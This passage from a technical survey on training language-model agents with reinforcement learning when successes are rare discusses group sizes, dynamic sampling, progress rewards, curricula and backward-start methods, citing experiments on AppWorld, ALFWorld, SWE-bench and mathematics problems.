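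Without dynamic sampling, a batch of 64 groups from this pool would contain about 29 mixed groups on easier tasks and one on a hard task. Dynamic sampling roughly doubles both numbers, but it also roughly doubles the number of attempts. An ordinary batch of 138 groups would yield the same number of mixed groups, with the same split between easier and hard tasks. The benefit of dynamic sampling is that every update uses the same number of mixed groups, with no zero-advantage attempts to dilute the average.

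On long tasks, redrawing also takes time. The program can check whether a group needs replacing only after its attempts finish, so each round of replacements takes as long as a whole attempt unless the program starts spare groups at the outset. If no task in the pool ever produces a mixed group, the redrawing never ends. Deng and colleagues note that GRPO training for robots assumes a starting model that supervised fine-tuning has already made somewhat competent.

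Full batches can also hide a fault in the tasks. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on long command-line tasks, using dynamic sampling with 24 attempts per group in every run. For one run, a language model wrote the tests without access to the correct answers, and the program discarded 88% of the groups. At that rate, filling a batch with eight mixed groups takes about 67 groups, or 1,600 attempts. Every batch was full, but the agent's average benchmark score went from 0.25 before training to 0.24 after.

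### Spending less on groups that produce no update

Dynamic sampling discards a group only after running all of its attempts. GRESO, a method developed for mathematics problems, tries to avoid running them at all. According to Zhai and Wang, it uses results from earlier passes through the training data to predict which problems will produce no update, and skips them.

This kind of prediction is risky on very hard tasks. If an agent passes a task once in 256 attempts on average, a prediction that the next group of eight will all fail is right 97% of the time. But a program that skips every task predicted to fail will never find the first pass, so it has to keep retrying some of them.

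Zhai and Wang instead stop some groups of attempts partway through. Their program pauses after ten of the 30 steps allowed in ALFWorld and compares the group's eight attempts. For each pair, it counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, then divides by the length of the longer sequence. If the average over all 28 pairs is below 0.12, meaning the attempts have been nearly identical so far, the program stops the group and leaves it out of the update.

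They first applied this rule to the 100 groups they had already collected, 39 of which had zero variance. It would have saved 14% of the steps by stopping 21 groups, of which 17 had zero variance and four were mixed. Even a perfect rule applied at step ten would have saved only 26%. All four mistakes involved agents that searched a room drawer by drawer in the same order, so their attempts began alike but ended differently.

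When they ran the same 100 tasks again with the rule switched on, it stopped 20 groups, 19 of which had zero variance in a matching run without the rule. Generating the attempts took 13% less time (95% confidence interval 8% to 19%). In full training runs with four random seeds, the rule cut total time by 10.7%. The trained agents also scored 2.5 percentage points higher on 50 unseen tasks, a gain of little more than one task.

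The saving could be larger on harder tasks, where more groups have zero variance. At a success rate of 1 in 256, a perfect rule applied a third of the way through would save about 65% of the steps, so a mixed group would take the equivalent of 92 attempts instead of about 260. The actual rule would save less, because it caught half of the groups in which every attempt passed but only 10 of the 25 in which every attempt failed. Failing attempts often differ from one another, which made those groups harder to catch.

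The rule could also stop groups that contain both passes and failures, which are the ones that provide a learning signal. Suppose seven attempts start identically and fail, while the eighth differs in four of its first ten actions and passes. The eighth attempt appears in only seven of the 28 pairs, and its distance from each of the others is at most 0.4, so the average is at most 0.1 and the program stops the group. When passes are rare, most mixed groups contain exactly one pass. Zhai and Wang tested the rule on tasks where 61% of groups were mixed, so their results do not show how often it would stop mixed groups when passes are rare.

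### The dispute over AppWorld's hardest tasks

The main case for larger groups of attempts comes from AppWorld, a benchmark with three tiers of tasks, where two projects reached opposite conclusions about the hardest tier. According to Pu and colleagues, the earlier project, LOOP (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025), used groups of at most eight attempts, gave partial credit for the fraction of tests passed, and left out the hardest tier because those tasks had proved harmful. LOOP's agent, based on a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, passed 72.6% of the normal test tasks and 47.2% of a harder test set that includes applications absent from training.

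Pu and colleagues argue that the hard tasks were harmful only because the groups were too small, so most groups produced no update and the rest produced noisy ones. Their recipe, CANOPY, keeps the hardest tier, uses a plain pass/fail reward, and adds a small KL penalty. At each of 90 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made 32 attempts at each of the 90 training tasks, and a single update used all 2,880 attempts.

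In a single run with up to 100 turns per task, the resulting agent passed 86.9% of the normal test tasks and 67.6% of the harder ones, which put it at the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026. Over four runs with the same limit, it averaged 83.2% on the normal test. With the 50-turn limit used in training, it averaged 79.5%. The untrained model averaged 32.4% with 100 turns.

These scores alone do not show that larger groups made the difference, since LOOP's agent used an older model and a different reward. Pu and colleagues therefore retrained their agent six times, changing one part of the training setup each time. All scores below are for the normal test with 50 turns.

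| Change to the recipe | Test tasks passed | Change in points | Policy entropy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | – | 0.217 |
| Partial credit for the fraction of tests passed | 77.7% | −1.8 | 0.194 |
| Averaging over each attempt's tokens first | 74.1% | −5.4 | 0.140 |
| No tasks from the hardest tier | 73.5% | −6.0 | 0.093 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% | −7.0 | 0.038 |
| 8 attempts per group instead of 32 | 63.1% | −16.4 | 0.156 |
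| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1% | −17.4 | 0.036 |

Each row comes from one training run. The researchers estimate a standard error of about half a point with the four evaluation runs, but this does not include variation between training runs. The two largest losses are probably too big to be due to chance.

### Did larger groups help, or just more attempts?

The run with eight attempts per group lost 16.4 points, but it trained on a quarter as many attempts, 64,800 instead of 259,200. Pu and colleagues call this the most important open question about their main claim. They suggest testing groups of eight with four times as many tasks per batch or four times as many steps, but did not run either test.

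Larger groups are not clearly better when the total number of attempts is the same. At a 5% success rate, a group of 32 attempts has an 81% chance of being mixed, meaning that it contains both passes and failures. Splitting the same 32 attempts into four groups of eight produces an average of 1.35 mixed groups. Both arrangements average 1.6 passes, so the larger group does not give the agent more successes to learn from.

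A larger group gives those successes more weight. If the program divides by the standard deviation, the advantages of the passing attempts total about 6.0 on average in one group of 32, compared with about 3.8 over four groups of eight. At a success rate of 50%, the two totals are nearly equal. Large groups therefore shift the update towards hard tasks, which fits Pu and colleagues' explanation. But a developer could get much the same shift by multiplying the advantages on hard tasks by a constant. A larger group also gives a less noisy estimate of the success rate.

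A shortage of mixed groups may not fully explain the low score of the agent with eight attempts per task. In its last training step, this agent passed about 93% of its attempts at the training tasks, compared with 99.7% for the full recipe. It had therefore learned most of what it practised, yet the gap grew from less than seven points in training to more than 16 points on new tasks. The remaining training failures may all have been in the hardest tier, so a shortage of signal there is still possible. Entropy collapse does not explain the low score, because the run without a KL penalty ended with much lower entropy and still scored nine points higher.

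The dispute with LOOP is about whether the hardest tasks hurt training when groups are small and help when groups are large. Testing this takes four runs, with 8 or 32 attempts per group, and with or without the hardest tasks. Pu and colleagues did three of them. With 32 attempts, the agent passed 79.5% of the test tasks when training included the hardest tasks and 73.5% when it did not. With 8 attempts and the hardest tasks, it passed 63.1%. They did not do the fourth run, with 8 attempts and without the hardest tasks, which is the closest to LOOP's setting. A score above 63.1% there would support their account that the hardest tasks hurt training when groups are small.

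Their experiments show that hard tasks can be useful with pass/fail rewards. LOOP's results do not contradict this, because LOOP used smaller groups, a different model and partial credit. But removing the hardest tier also left the agent with fewer and less varied tasks, so the six-point loss may not be due to the difficulty of the removed tasks.

An agent can evidently learn poorly even from large groups of attempts. The ablation that hurt performance most kept the groups at 32 attempts and retained the hardest tasks. It split each batch in half for two consecutive updates, so the second update used attempts generated before the first. This also doubled the number of updates and halved the number of attempts used in each. Pu and colleagues say they cannot tell which of these changes caused the drop, but they rule out clipping because less than 0.3% of tokens reached the clipping limit.

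The KL penalty mattered only late in training. Runs with and without it improved at almost the same rate for the first half. After about step 70, when few mixed groups remained, the run without it lost most of its remaining entropy. That run's score on a separate set of development tasks stalled at 81.6%, while the run with it rose to 87.3%.

Partial credit made little difference with groups of 32 attempts, but nearly every task soon produced passes in groups of that size. The main advantage of partial credit is that it can rank attempts that all failed. A test with groups of eight, or with much harder tasks, would show whether that advantage matters.

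### How rare were the passes?

All-fail groups disappeared from the AppWorld run after about ten steps, when the agent had made only about 320 attempts at each task. Even the hardest training tasks had therefore become solvable after a few hundred tries. Each attempt was also short enough to repeat on this scale. If each attempt took 12 hours, the 259,200 attempts in the main run would take 3.1 million hours of running time, or about 355 years.

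Larger groups become less practical as success gets rarer, because the size needed grows in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the success rate. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu et al.) calculates that at a success rate of 1%, a group needs at least 299 attempts to keep the chance that they all fail below 5%. At a success rate of 1 in 256, going from 8 attempts to 32 raises the share of groups with both successes and failures from 3.1% to 11.8%, slightly less than the fourfold increase in attempts.

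Pu and colleagues also claim that training gave the agent abilities that resampling the original model could not reach. In a single run, the trained agent passed 86.9% of the normal test tasks, while the untrained model passed 58.9% of them at least once in four tries. But a model that passes a task once in 50 attempts on average would fail all four tries 92% of the time. The comparison therefore shows that the trained agent is far more reliable, but the original model might still pass some of the remaining tasks with more attempts.

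They limit their conclusion to agents that work in a code interpreter or command line for tens of turns and produce results a program can check. One of their suggestions for future work is to adapt each group's size to the agent's current success rate. This would free up attempts from tasks the agent has mastered, but a task with a success rate of 1 in 256 would still need hundreds of attempts.

### A second test on software repair

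Pu and colleagues applied the same principles to repairing real software projects, where attempts are longer and take more compute. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 5,639 tasks from 1,667 projects, with 16 attempts per group. To keep the test fair, they removed training tasks from any project that appears in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug reports and similar requests they tested the model on.

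The share of test tasks the agent solved rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, averaged over four runs. The share it solved at least once in four runs rose from 43.8% to 58.0%. Raising the limits on turns and text after training brought the four-run average to 50.2%.

This is good evidence that the recipe is not specific to AppWorld, but weaker evidence about the recipe's individual parts. The researchers did not repeat the group-size comparison on these tasks. They also did not use a pure pass/fail reward, since the −0.2 penalty for attempts without a usable patch could produce an update even when every attempt in a group failed.

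The agent also had far fewer attempts at each task. Training went through the task set about three times, giving it 48 attempts per task, compared with 2,880 on AppWorld. On a task with an initial success rate of 1 in 256, it would have had only a 17% chance of passing at least once, unless practice on other tasks improved its odds. The average gain may therefore come mostly from tasks the agent could already solve occasionally, although the published scores do not separate these tasks from the rest.

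### Does near-zero success require partial credit?

Researchers on two projects argue that sampling more attempts is not enough on long tasks and that the reward has to reflect progress. Both teams compared training on such a reward with training on pass/fail rewards.

In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu and colleagues had one model invent tasks for another. The first model explored the environment, carried out a task and saved the final state as the correct answer. In one version, the second model earned a reward only for reaching that final state. In the other, the first model also saved intermediate states, and a failed attempt earned credit for the fraction of them it reached. Both versions used groups of 16. One of the three test environments was ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments.

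| Environment | Final check only | With credit for intermediate states |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65.7% | 84.3% |
| ScienceWorld | 24.7% | 42.9% |
| AppWorld | 45.8% | 59.7% |

On AppWorld, the gains were concentrated on tasks that needed many dependent operations. But the two versions differed in their tasks as well as in the reward for failed attempts, because the task-inventing model also received a bonus for each intermediate step it declared. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the finer reward.

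Success was also well above zero in this experiment. The task-inventing model earned its highest reward for difficulty when the other model solved a task half the time. When training used only the final check, about 39% of AppWorld attempts earned 0 at the end of training, so about 61% passed. Some tasks may still have produced only failures, but most of the gain probably did not come from groups with no passes.

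The experiment by Hu and colleagues is closer to the problem of very rare success. After each turn, a program compares the agent's files with known correct intermediate results and calculates a progress score between 0 and 1. Every attempt earns a quarter of its final progress score, and a passing attempt earns an additional 1, so a pass always earns more than a failure. Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on the easiest tier of their tasks, once with this reward and once with pass/fail alone. They then tested both versions on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, with five attempts at each task.

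| Training | Average graded score | Attempts that passed | Tasks passed at least once in five | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | – |
| Pass/fail reward | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| Progress reward | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |

Pass/fail training did not measurably improve results on these tasks, even with 24 attempts per group and dynamic sampling to fill every batch with mixed groups. Each step also took nearly twice as much computing time as with the progress reward, probably in large part because groups in which every attempt failed had to be redrawn. With the progress reward, those groups could be kept if their attempts made different amounts of progress.

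There is only weak evidence that the progress reward taught the agent to pass more tasks. The rise from 6% to 11% means the agent passed two tasks instead of one, and successful attempts rose by only about one in 90. The average graded score gives partial credit, as the training reward does, so it can improve without the agent finishing more tasks. In another run, which used the same progress scores but normalised them over whole attempts instead of turn by turn, the agent passed no more tasks than it did with pass/fail training. The extra task may therefore have depended on how the program assigned credit to individual turns.

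Hu and colleagues say the advantage over pass/fail training was larger for a model with 27 billion parameters, but they give no figures for that comparison. They also tested this larger model on one kind of task, rebuilding a company's data warehouse from faulty records. The untrained model and the trained one each made eight attempts at each of 12 versions of the task. All 192 attempts failed, so none of the 24 groups was mixed, and a pass/fail reward would have produced no update from any of them. The progress scores differed within every group.

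Some of these failures don't show that the agent couldn't do the work. In one of the trained model's groups, five attempts ran out of space at about 65,000 tokens and two submitted an incomplete warehouse. The remaining attempt built a complete warehouse but never submitted it, so it failed too. Across the dataset, 52% of the untrained model's attempts ran out of space before submitting anything. A higher token limit might have let some attempts pass without any change to the reward.

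Each model failed all 96 attempts, but its average success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, 62% of groups of 32 attempts would contain both passes and failures, and larger groups would be a practical remedy. At 0.1%, only 3% of groups would contain both, and the developer would need about 1,000 attempts to see one pass.

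## Can shorter tasks or a head start make success common enough to learn from?

If an agent passes a task once in 1,000 attempts, a developer can run thousands of attempts or let the agent practise on something easier first. The easier practice can use the same pass/fail reward. The agent starts on tasks, or from points within a task, where it already passes fairly often, and moves on to harder ones as it improves. Researchers call this a curriculum.

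The possible gain is large. In the earlier example with a constant failure rate, an agent with a two-hour half-life passes a 16-hour task once in 256 attempts, and about 3% of its groups of eight are mixed. If practice on two-hour tasks doubles its half-life to four hours, it passes the 16-hour task once in 16 attempts and 40% of its groups are mixed, before the developer has run any 16-hour attempts. This works only if what the agent learns on short tasks carries over to long ones, and experiments have produced conflicting results about when it does.

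### Adding one problem at a time

The arithmetic chains of Motwani and colleagues suit a curriculum well because every chain of five problems contains shorter chains with known answers. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct for 200 steps at each length, starting with single problems and working up to chains of five. The model earned a reward only if its last answer was right. Three comparison runs used the same total compute but trained only on single problems, only on chains of five, or on an equal mix of all five lengths.

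| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Equal mix of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum, after the two-problem stage | 85.9% | 56.2% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 6.3% |
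| Curriculum, after the four-problem stage | 85.5% | 57.1% | 40.1% | 18.2% | 9.2% |
| Curriculum, after the five-problem stage | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The curriculum raised the success rate on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.8%, while training only on those chains lowered it. All but 0.6 percentage points of the gain came before the last stage, the only one that used chains of five.

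Training on shorter chains did make the longest ones easier to learn from. If all chains of five were equally hard, about 25% of the untrained model's groups of eight would be mixed, compared with 54% by the start of the last stage. But training didn't make the model better at the fifth problem itself. Its success rate on chains of five was 53% of its rate on chains of four before training and 52% afterwards. It passed more chains of five because it got through the first four problems more often.

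The model also improved on chains longer than any in its training. On chains of eight, its measured success rate rose from 0% to 2.2%. At that rate, about half of all groups of 32 attempts would contain both successes and failures, so a developer could probably have continued the curriculum. Motwani and colleagues found that the trained model still outperformed the original on chains of six to eight when each had 128 tries, and they take this as evidence that it had learned new skills.

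This is a modest test of the idea. The untrained model already passed one in 28 chains of five, so success was uncommon but not close to zero, and the trained model still failed nine times in ten. Rare success also can't explain why the equal mix failed, since it lost accuracy even on chains of two.

Developers usually have many more short tasks than long ones. In another experiment, Motwani and colleagues kept the total number of training problems fixed but used more short chains and fewer long ones. When the shift was mild, the model did as well as it did with equal numbers of each length, though it needed more training.

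### When a curriculum makes the cost polynomial

With direct training on full-length chains, the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with chain length. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in the same simplified model, a curriculum reduces this to polynomial growth, such as with the square or cube of the length.

The developer first chooses a success rate *c* that the model should reach on the full chain of *h* steps. The model trains on chains of one step, then two, then three. It moves to the next length only when it gets the newest step right with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small enough that

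$$(1-\varepsilon)^h\ \ge\ c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon\approx\frac{\ln(1/c)}{h}$$

For a 50-step chain and a target of 50%, ε is about 1.4%, so the model has to get each step right 98.6% of the time before the chain grows. It therefore starts every stage able to get all the earlier steps right in at least half its attempts. If it gets an unpractised step right 80% of the time, it passes at least 40% of its attempts at the start of each stage. If it started on 50-step chains with the same 80% success rate on every step, it would pass about one attempt in 70,000.

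Passes are therefore common throughout, but failures on the newest step become rare towards the end of a stage, so the batch has to be large enough to include some. The number of attempts per update grows in proportion to 1/ε, and thus to *h*. In the example, it is on the order of 70.

The proof depends on several assumptions. The result must be checkable at every chain length. Once all the earlier steps are right, the model must already have a reasonable chance of getting the new one right. It must not forget the earlier steps, and Motwani and colleagues consider forgetting unlikely because every longer chain includes those steps. The gradient for a step must not fade too quickly as the model masters it. Finally, the proof assumes that the model has separate weights for each position, so learning to handle one position can't damage the skill specific to another, although it might in a real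 language model.

The paper's experiment did not follow the theorem's rule for moving to longer chains, because each stage lasted a fixed 200 steps. To pass half of all five-problem chains, the model would need to be about 87% reliable at each position. Training moved to chains of three when the model's reliability on the second problem was about 65%. The theorem may explain why the curriculum helped, but it does not predict how much.

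Motwani and colleagues also show that with a reward after every correct step, the training required grows at the same rate as with the curriculum. Both methods need similar information, since a developer who can check chains of every length can also check every step. The curriculum's advantage is that its last stage uses a pass/fail reward on the whole task, so the agent can't do well by collecting partial credit.

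### Limits on time and turns

Cutting an attempt short takes less work than designing shorter tasks. *KLong* does this for an agent that reproduces machine-learning research. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, which can take more than 12 hours. Training stopped each attempt after two hours at first, then four, then six.

In this system, a second language model scores the agent's code against a detailed list of criteria, so the reward is not pass/fail and an unfinished reproduction can still earn credit. On PaperBench, a test of this kind of work, the agent's average score rose from 55.9 before reinforcement learning to 57.3 after the two-hour stage, 58.7 after the four-hour stage and 62.6 after the six-hour stage. The experiment did not include a run that allowed six hours throughout, so the gains may come from additional training or the longer limit itself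 rather than from the gradual increase.

The result would have been very different with a pass/fail check. If a task takes at least 12 hours, every attempt stopped after two hours fails, so the rewards in each group have zero variance and GRPO provides no learning signal. With a pass/fail reward, a short limit is useful only if the agent can finish some of the tasks within it. The agent can then learn from those successes without spending compute on long failures, but it can't learn from successes on the longer tasks until the limit is raised.

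The agent improved only slightly on benchmarks with a pass/fail check. After reinforcement learning, it solved 314 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304; eight of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from seven; and 23 of 300 software-security tasks, up from 15.

ScalingInter-RL, a method from *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), limits the number of turns the agent can take instead of hours. The limit starts low and rises in stages, so the agent first learns what it can complete quickly and later gets more room to explore. The reward comes at the end of an attempt but can take any value between 0 and 1, so whether it is pass/fail depends on how each environment scores its tasks.

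### Learning from demonstrations first

A developer can also raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins by training the model to imitate successful attempts. *KLong* used thousands of attempts by a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, filtered for quality. Many were too long for the agent to read at once, so the researchers split them into overlapping pieces and put the task and the notes on the research paper at the start of each piece. This supervised training raised the average PaperBench score by 17.3 points, while all three stages of reinforcement learning together added 6.7. It also increased the average length of an attempt from 115 turns to 733.

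In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) had much less success with demonstrations in mathematics. They collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, and trained the model on 256 of them. Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward raised the share of attempts that passed from 0.6% to 13.6%. (The starting rate is above zero because a model that passes a problem once in a few hundred attempts will often fail 128 in a row.) Supervised training on human-written solutions reached only 2.0%. When reinforcement learning followed the supervised training, the model solved virtually no more of the hard problems than with reinforcement learning alone.

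They think this happens because people write solutions very differently from how the model reasons. If the model trains on these solutions for long enough to copy them closely, it memorises them and its entropy falls, so it explores less during reinforcement learning. If training stops early, the model can't reliably write in either style. They also tried demonstrations that began with part of a human solution and continued with the model's own successful work. Those did better, at 5.1%, but still worse than reinforcement learning alone.

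KLong's demonstrations came from another language model doing the same kind of work with tools, which may be why imitation worked so well there, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to be sure. *Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) raises two general objections to warm-up. Successful attempts at long tasks are expensive to collect, and a model that imitates them too closely may explore too little afterwards.

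### Starting near the end

If a developer has one successful attempt and can restore its intermediate states, they can start the agent a few steps before the finish and use the same final check. Once the agent usually passes from there, the developer moves the starting point a little earlier, and repeats this until the agent is doing the whole task.

In the step model, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right passes a 500-step task 0.66% of the time, but 61% of the time if it starts 50 steps before the end. Suppose practice raises its reliability on each of those last 50 steps to 99.9%. If it then starts 100 steps before the end, it passes 58% of the time at first, compared with 37% without the practice. If the starting point keeps moving back 50 steps after the same improvement, the agent passes about 39% of its first attempts at the full task.

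The idea of giving an agent a head start comes from robotics and games. In 2017, Florensa and colleagues trained simulated robots from positions near the goal and gradually moved the starting positions away from it. In 2018, Resnick and colleagues applied a similar method to games, moving the starting points backwards along a successful demonstration.

*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to language-model agents in ALFWorld and WebShop, with a pass/fail reward. An agent practised from one point in a successful attempt until it passed often enough, then from a point a fixed number of steps earlier. After 60 training steps, one agent passed more than 80% of the time from points with about 60% of the task left.

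They also changed how the training program assigns credit. From each starting point, the agent makes eight short openings, and the program then runs two continuations from each different situation those openings reach. An opening gets credit if its continuations pass more often than average. Suppose both continuations pass after one opening, one passes after a second, and none pass after the other six. The average success rate over the eight openings is 19%, so the best opening gets an advantage of +0.81, the second-best gets +0.31, and the other six get −0.19. The program compares each continuation only with the other one from the same situation. It can therefore credit a good opening and still penalize a bad ending that follows it, without rewarding partial progress or training a value function to predict success.

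Practising along a single successful attempt narrows what the agent does. Late in the backward stage on WebShop, each group of eight openings led to only 2.2 different situations on average, and in 46% of groups all eight led to the same one. Du and colleagues therefore added a forward stage, in which the agent starts at the beginning and the program runs continuations from the situations the agent's own actions lead to. The average number of different situations rose to 6.7 early in that stage and then settled at 4.9.

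Trained with the backward stage alone, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 68.8% on WebShop. Adding the forward stage raised this to 74.7%. The new way of assigning credit raised it to 76.6% when used only in the backward stage and to 80.2% in both. Ordinary GRPO scored 56.8%, but Du and colleagues took that figure from earlier work, so differences in training setup may account for part of the gap. They also tested one trained model three times instead of training three models, so their margins of error don't show how much results vary between training runs.

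These tasks were short, with at most 15 turns in WebShop and 50 in ALFWorld. On a long software task, the program would have to restore the project's files, any running processes and the text the agent had already read. A sealed copy of a project makes that feasible, but restoring the state is much harder if the agent has sent emails or changed a live website. If the reference attempt came from another model, the agent also has to continue from a history it probably would not have produced.

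Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs successful reference attempts and reliable restarts, and that it gives no signal if every continuation fails. That is unlikely at first because the agent starts near the end, but progress can stall later if the agent's early steps never reach a point from which it can finish.

### Giving the agent the opening of a solution

The main method in *POPE* gives the model the opening of a known solution and has it write the rest. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues tried openings of several lengths and kept the shortest one that let the untrained model solve the problem at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the hard-problem prompts included an opening. The model learned only from the text it wrote itself, so it was never trained to imitate the human solution.

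The table shows the results with and without openings. It also shows the results of adding easy problems, which the untrained model solved about 30% of the time. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition that was not part of the training. No test included an opening.

| Training problems | Attempts passed, hard problems | Hard problems passed at least once in 16 | Attempts passed, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
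| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| 256 hard, with openings | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| 256 hard, with openings, 256 easy | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% |
| 256 hard, with openings, about 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

Without easy problems, the openings raised the share of successful attempts by only two percentage points, but the model solved more of the problems at least once. With about 1,000 easy problems included, the openings raised the share of successful attempts from 2.2% to 14.0%. The model trained on the hard problems in the table, so these scores show whether it could learn them at all but are weak evidence of how it would do on new problems of the same difficulty.

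Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with an opening helps the model when it has none because a reasoning model often goes back over the opening, checks it and tries other routes, and so practises from situations it could also reach by itself. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to the opening. It then did better on problems that came with an opening and worse on those that did not, as their explanation predicts.

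An agent may benefit less because it can't always undo its actions. For example, it can't reverse a deletion unless someone kept a copy. Giving an agent the equivalent of a written opening means carrying out the first actions of a known solution, which requires the same kind of reset as a backward curriculum.

Hints from the environment are a weaker kind of head start. In ScienceWorld, Yuan and colleagues had the environment suggest valid actions early in some attempts during the first half of training. In the second half, it instead reported the agent's progress later in the attempt. A 4-billion-parameter model passed 3.9% of test tasks before training. Training with GRPO raised this to 34.4% with hints and 28.9% without them. The tests included no hints. The two scores from training are the best from repeated tests, so they are probably somewhat too high.

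To give hints, the developer needs a program that can identify useful actions. All attempts in a group should get the same hints, because otherwise GRPO gives a high advantage to the attempts that had help, whatever the agent did. Yuan and colleagues found that inconsistent hints within a group made training less stable. On a different benchmark, they found that some agents trained with hints were worse at noticing when a user's request lacked essential information.

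### Why easy problems can hold back hard ones

*POPE* also provides the main evidence against relying on easy tasks. When Qu and colleagues added easy problems without openings, the model did worse on the hard ones, and the more they added, the fewer of its attempts passed. Even easier problems, which the untrained model solved about 60% of the time, did not help. Meanwhile, the model's score on AIME rose from 49.6% to 61.9%. A developer who watched only that score would miss that the model was learning less and less from the hardest problems.

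Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a term from earlier reinforcement learning research. The gradient for a task is proportional to its success rate, so the tasks an agent already passes dominate the early updates. Because all tasks share the same weights, updates that help with the easy tasks can make the hard ones harder to learn.

To isolate the effect, one experiment in the paper trained a model on one hard problem and one easy one. When the easy problem was unrelated to the hard one, the model took much longer to solve the hard problem than when it trained on that problem alone. The effect of a closely related easy problem is less clear. The paper's text describes a slight speed-up, but a figure caption describes many more training steps than with the hard problem alone.

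Part of the loss in the larger experiment could simply come from having fewer hard problems in each update. If each update uses a fixed number of problems, adding about 1,000 easy problems to 256 hard ones leaves only about a fifth of each batch for the hard ones. But this should only slow learning, and performance on the hard problems leveled off below what the model reached when trained on hard problems alone.

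This seems to contradict the curriculum of Motwani and colleagues, in which training on easy tasks roughly tripled the success rate on hard ones. One important difference is that their easy tasks were parts of the hard ones. A model that can solve a chain of two problems can already do the first two-fifths of a chain of five. But learning to solve a geometry problem may not help it at all to prove an inequality.

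The timing also differed, because Motwani and colleagues trained on one length at a time, so chains of two never competed with chains of five in the same update. Their equal mix failed, which fits the account of ray interference and suggests that even closely related easy tasks can interfere with learning harder ones if the agent practises everything at once.

Huang and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the gaps between levels of difficulty. In the simplified task described earlier, a model applies a list of operations in order, and the gradient for long lists is almost zero. They prove that training on a mixture of lengths can overcome this in polynomial time, even when only the final result is rewarded. If each length is a small multiple of the one before, the model is still learning from the shorter lists when the next length becomes learnable. If the gap is large, progress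 stalls for a long time and then the model improves suddenly. They saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers with more and more digits. With large gaps, some models never learned the longer multiplications.

This explanation fits the experiments by Qu and colleagues, who mixed problems that the model solved about 30% of the time with problems it had failed 128 times in a row, and included none of intermediate difficulty. It does not fit the equal mix of arithmetic chains. Their length increased by one problem at a time, and the untrained model's success rate fell fairly gradually, so under this theory the mix should work. Training on household tasks of every length did work in ALFWorld.

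So mixing difficulties isn't always harmful, but none of these experiments shows exactly when it does harm. The safer approach is to use easy tasks that give practice in steps the hard task needs, and to increase the difficulty gradually. A direct test would repeat the experiment by Qu and colleagues using easy problems made from the steps of the hard solutions, and compare training on the easy problems first with mixing them in from the start.

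### Long tasks that do not divide

Many long tasks have no natural shorter version with its own check. Suppose an agent has to move a large program to a new database. The program may fail all its tests until almost every part is ready. In that case, an agent that completed half the job would still fail, and a shorter time limit would guarantee failure. Someone could write separate tests for each stage, but that takes skilled labour, and the developer could also use those tests to give partial credit.

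If a finished solution exists, the developer can leave part of it in place. Suppose a task requires five fixes, and the agent gets each one right 30% of the time. It gets all five right only once in about 410 attempts, and 2% of its groups of eight attempts include both passes and failures. If four of the fixes are already in place, it passes 30% of the time, and 94% of its groups include both. The original tests are still the only check. Once the agent can make the last fix 90% of the time, the developer removes another. The agent then passes 27% of the time at first, because it needs both the fix it has practised and a new one.

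This resembles a backward curriculum but does not require a record of how anyone found the solution. Without that record, it leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. The agent practises completing somebody else's design, while on the full task it has to decide which files to change and how the parts should fit together. It faces those early decisions only when the developer removes most of the solution, and its success rate could drop sharply at that point.

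If no solution is known, the agent has to find the first one itself, which can take thousands of hours of running time when each attempt lasts 12 hours. Ordinary training uses the successful attempt for one update, or for a few if the program reuses the data. If the developer has saved the attempt's intermediate states, they can serve as starting points for a whole backward curriculum. An attempt that starts one hour before the end would take about an hour instead of 12, and the agent would probably pass much more often.

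## Can the same pass/fail results be turned into better updates?

A developer can keep the tasks, the attempts and the pass/fail check, and change only the formula that turns results into advantages. Some formulas shift weight from easy tasks to hard ones, which helps if the agent sometimes passes the hard ones. Others produce an update even when every attempt fails, but failed attempts show only what not to repeat.

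### Rewarding at least one pass in several attempts

Ordinary training raises the chance that a single attempt passes. A developer can instead train for pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \nabla\,\text{pass@}k=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

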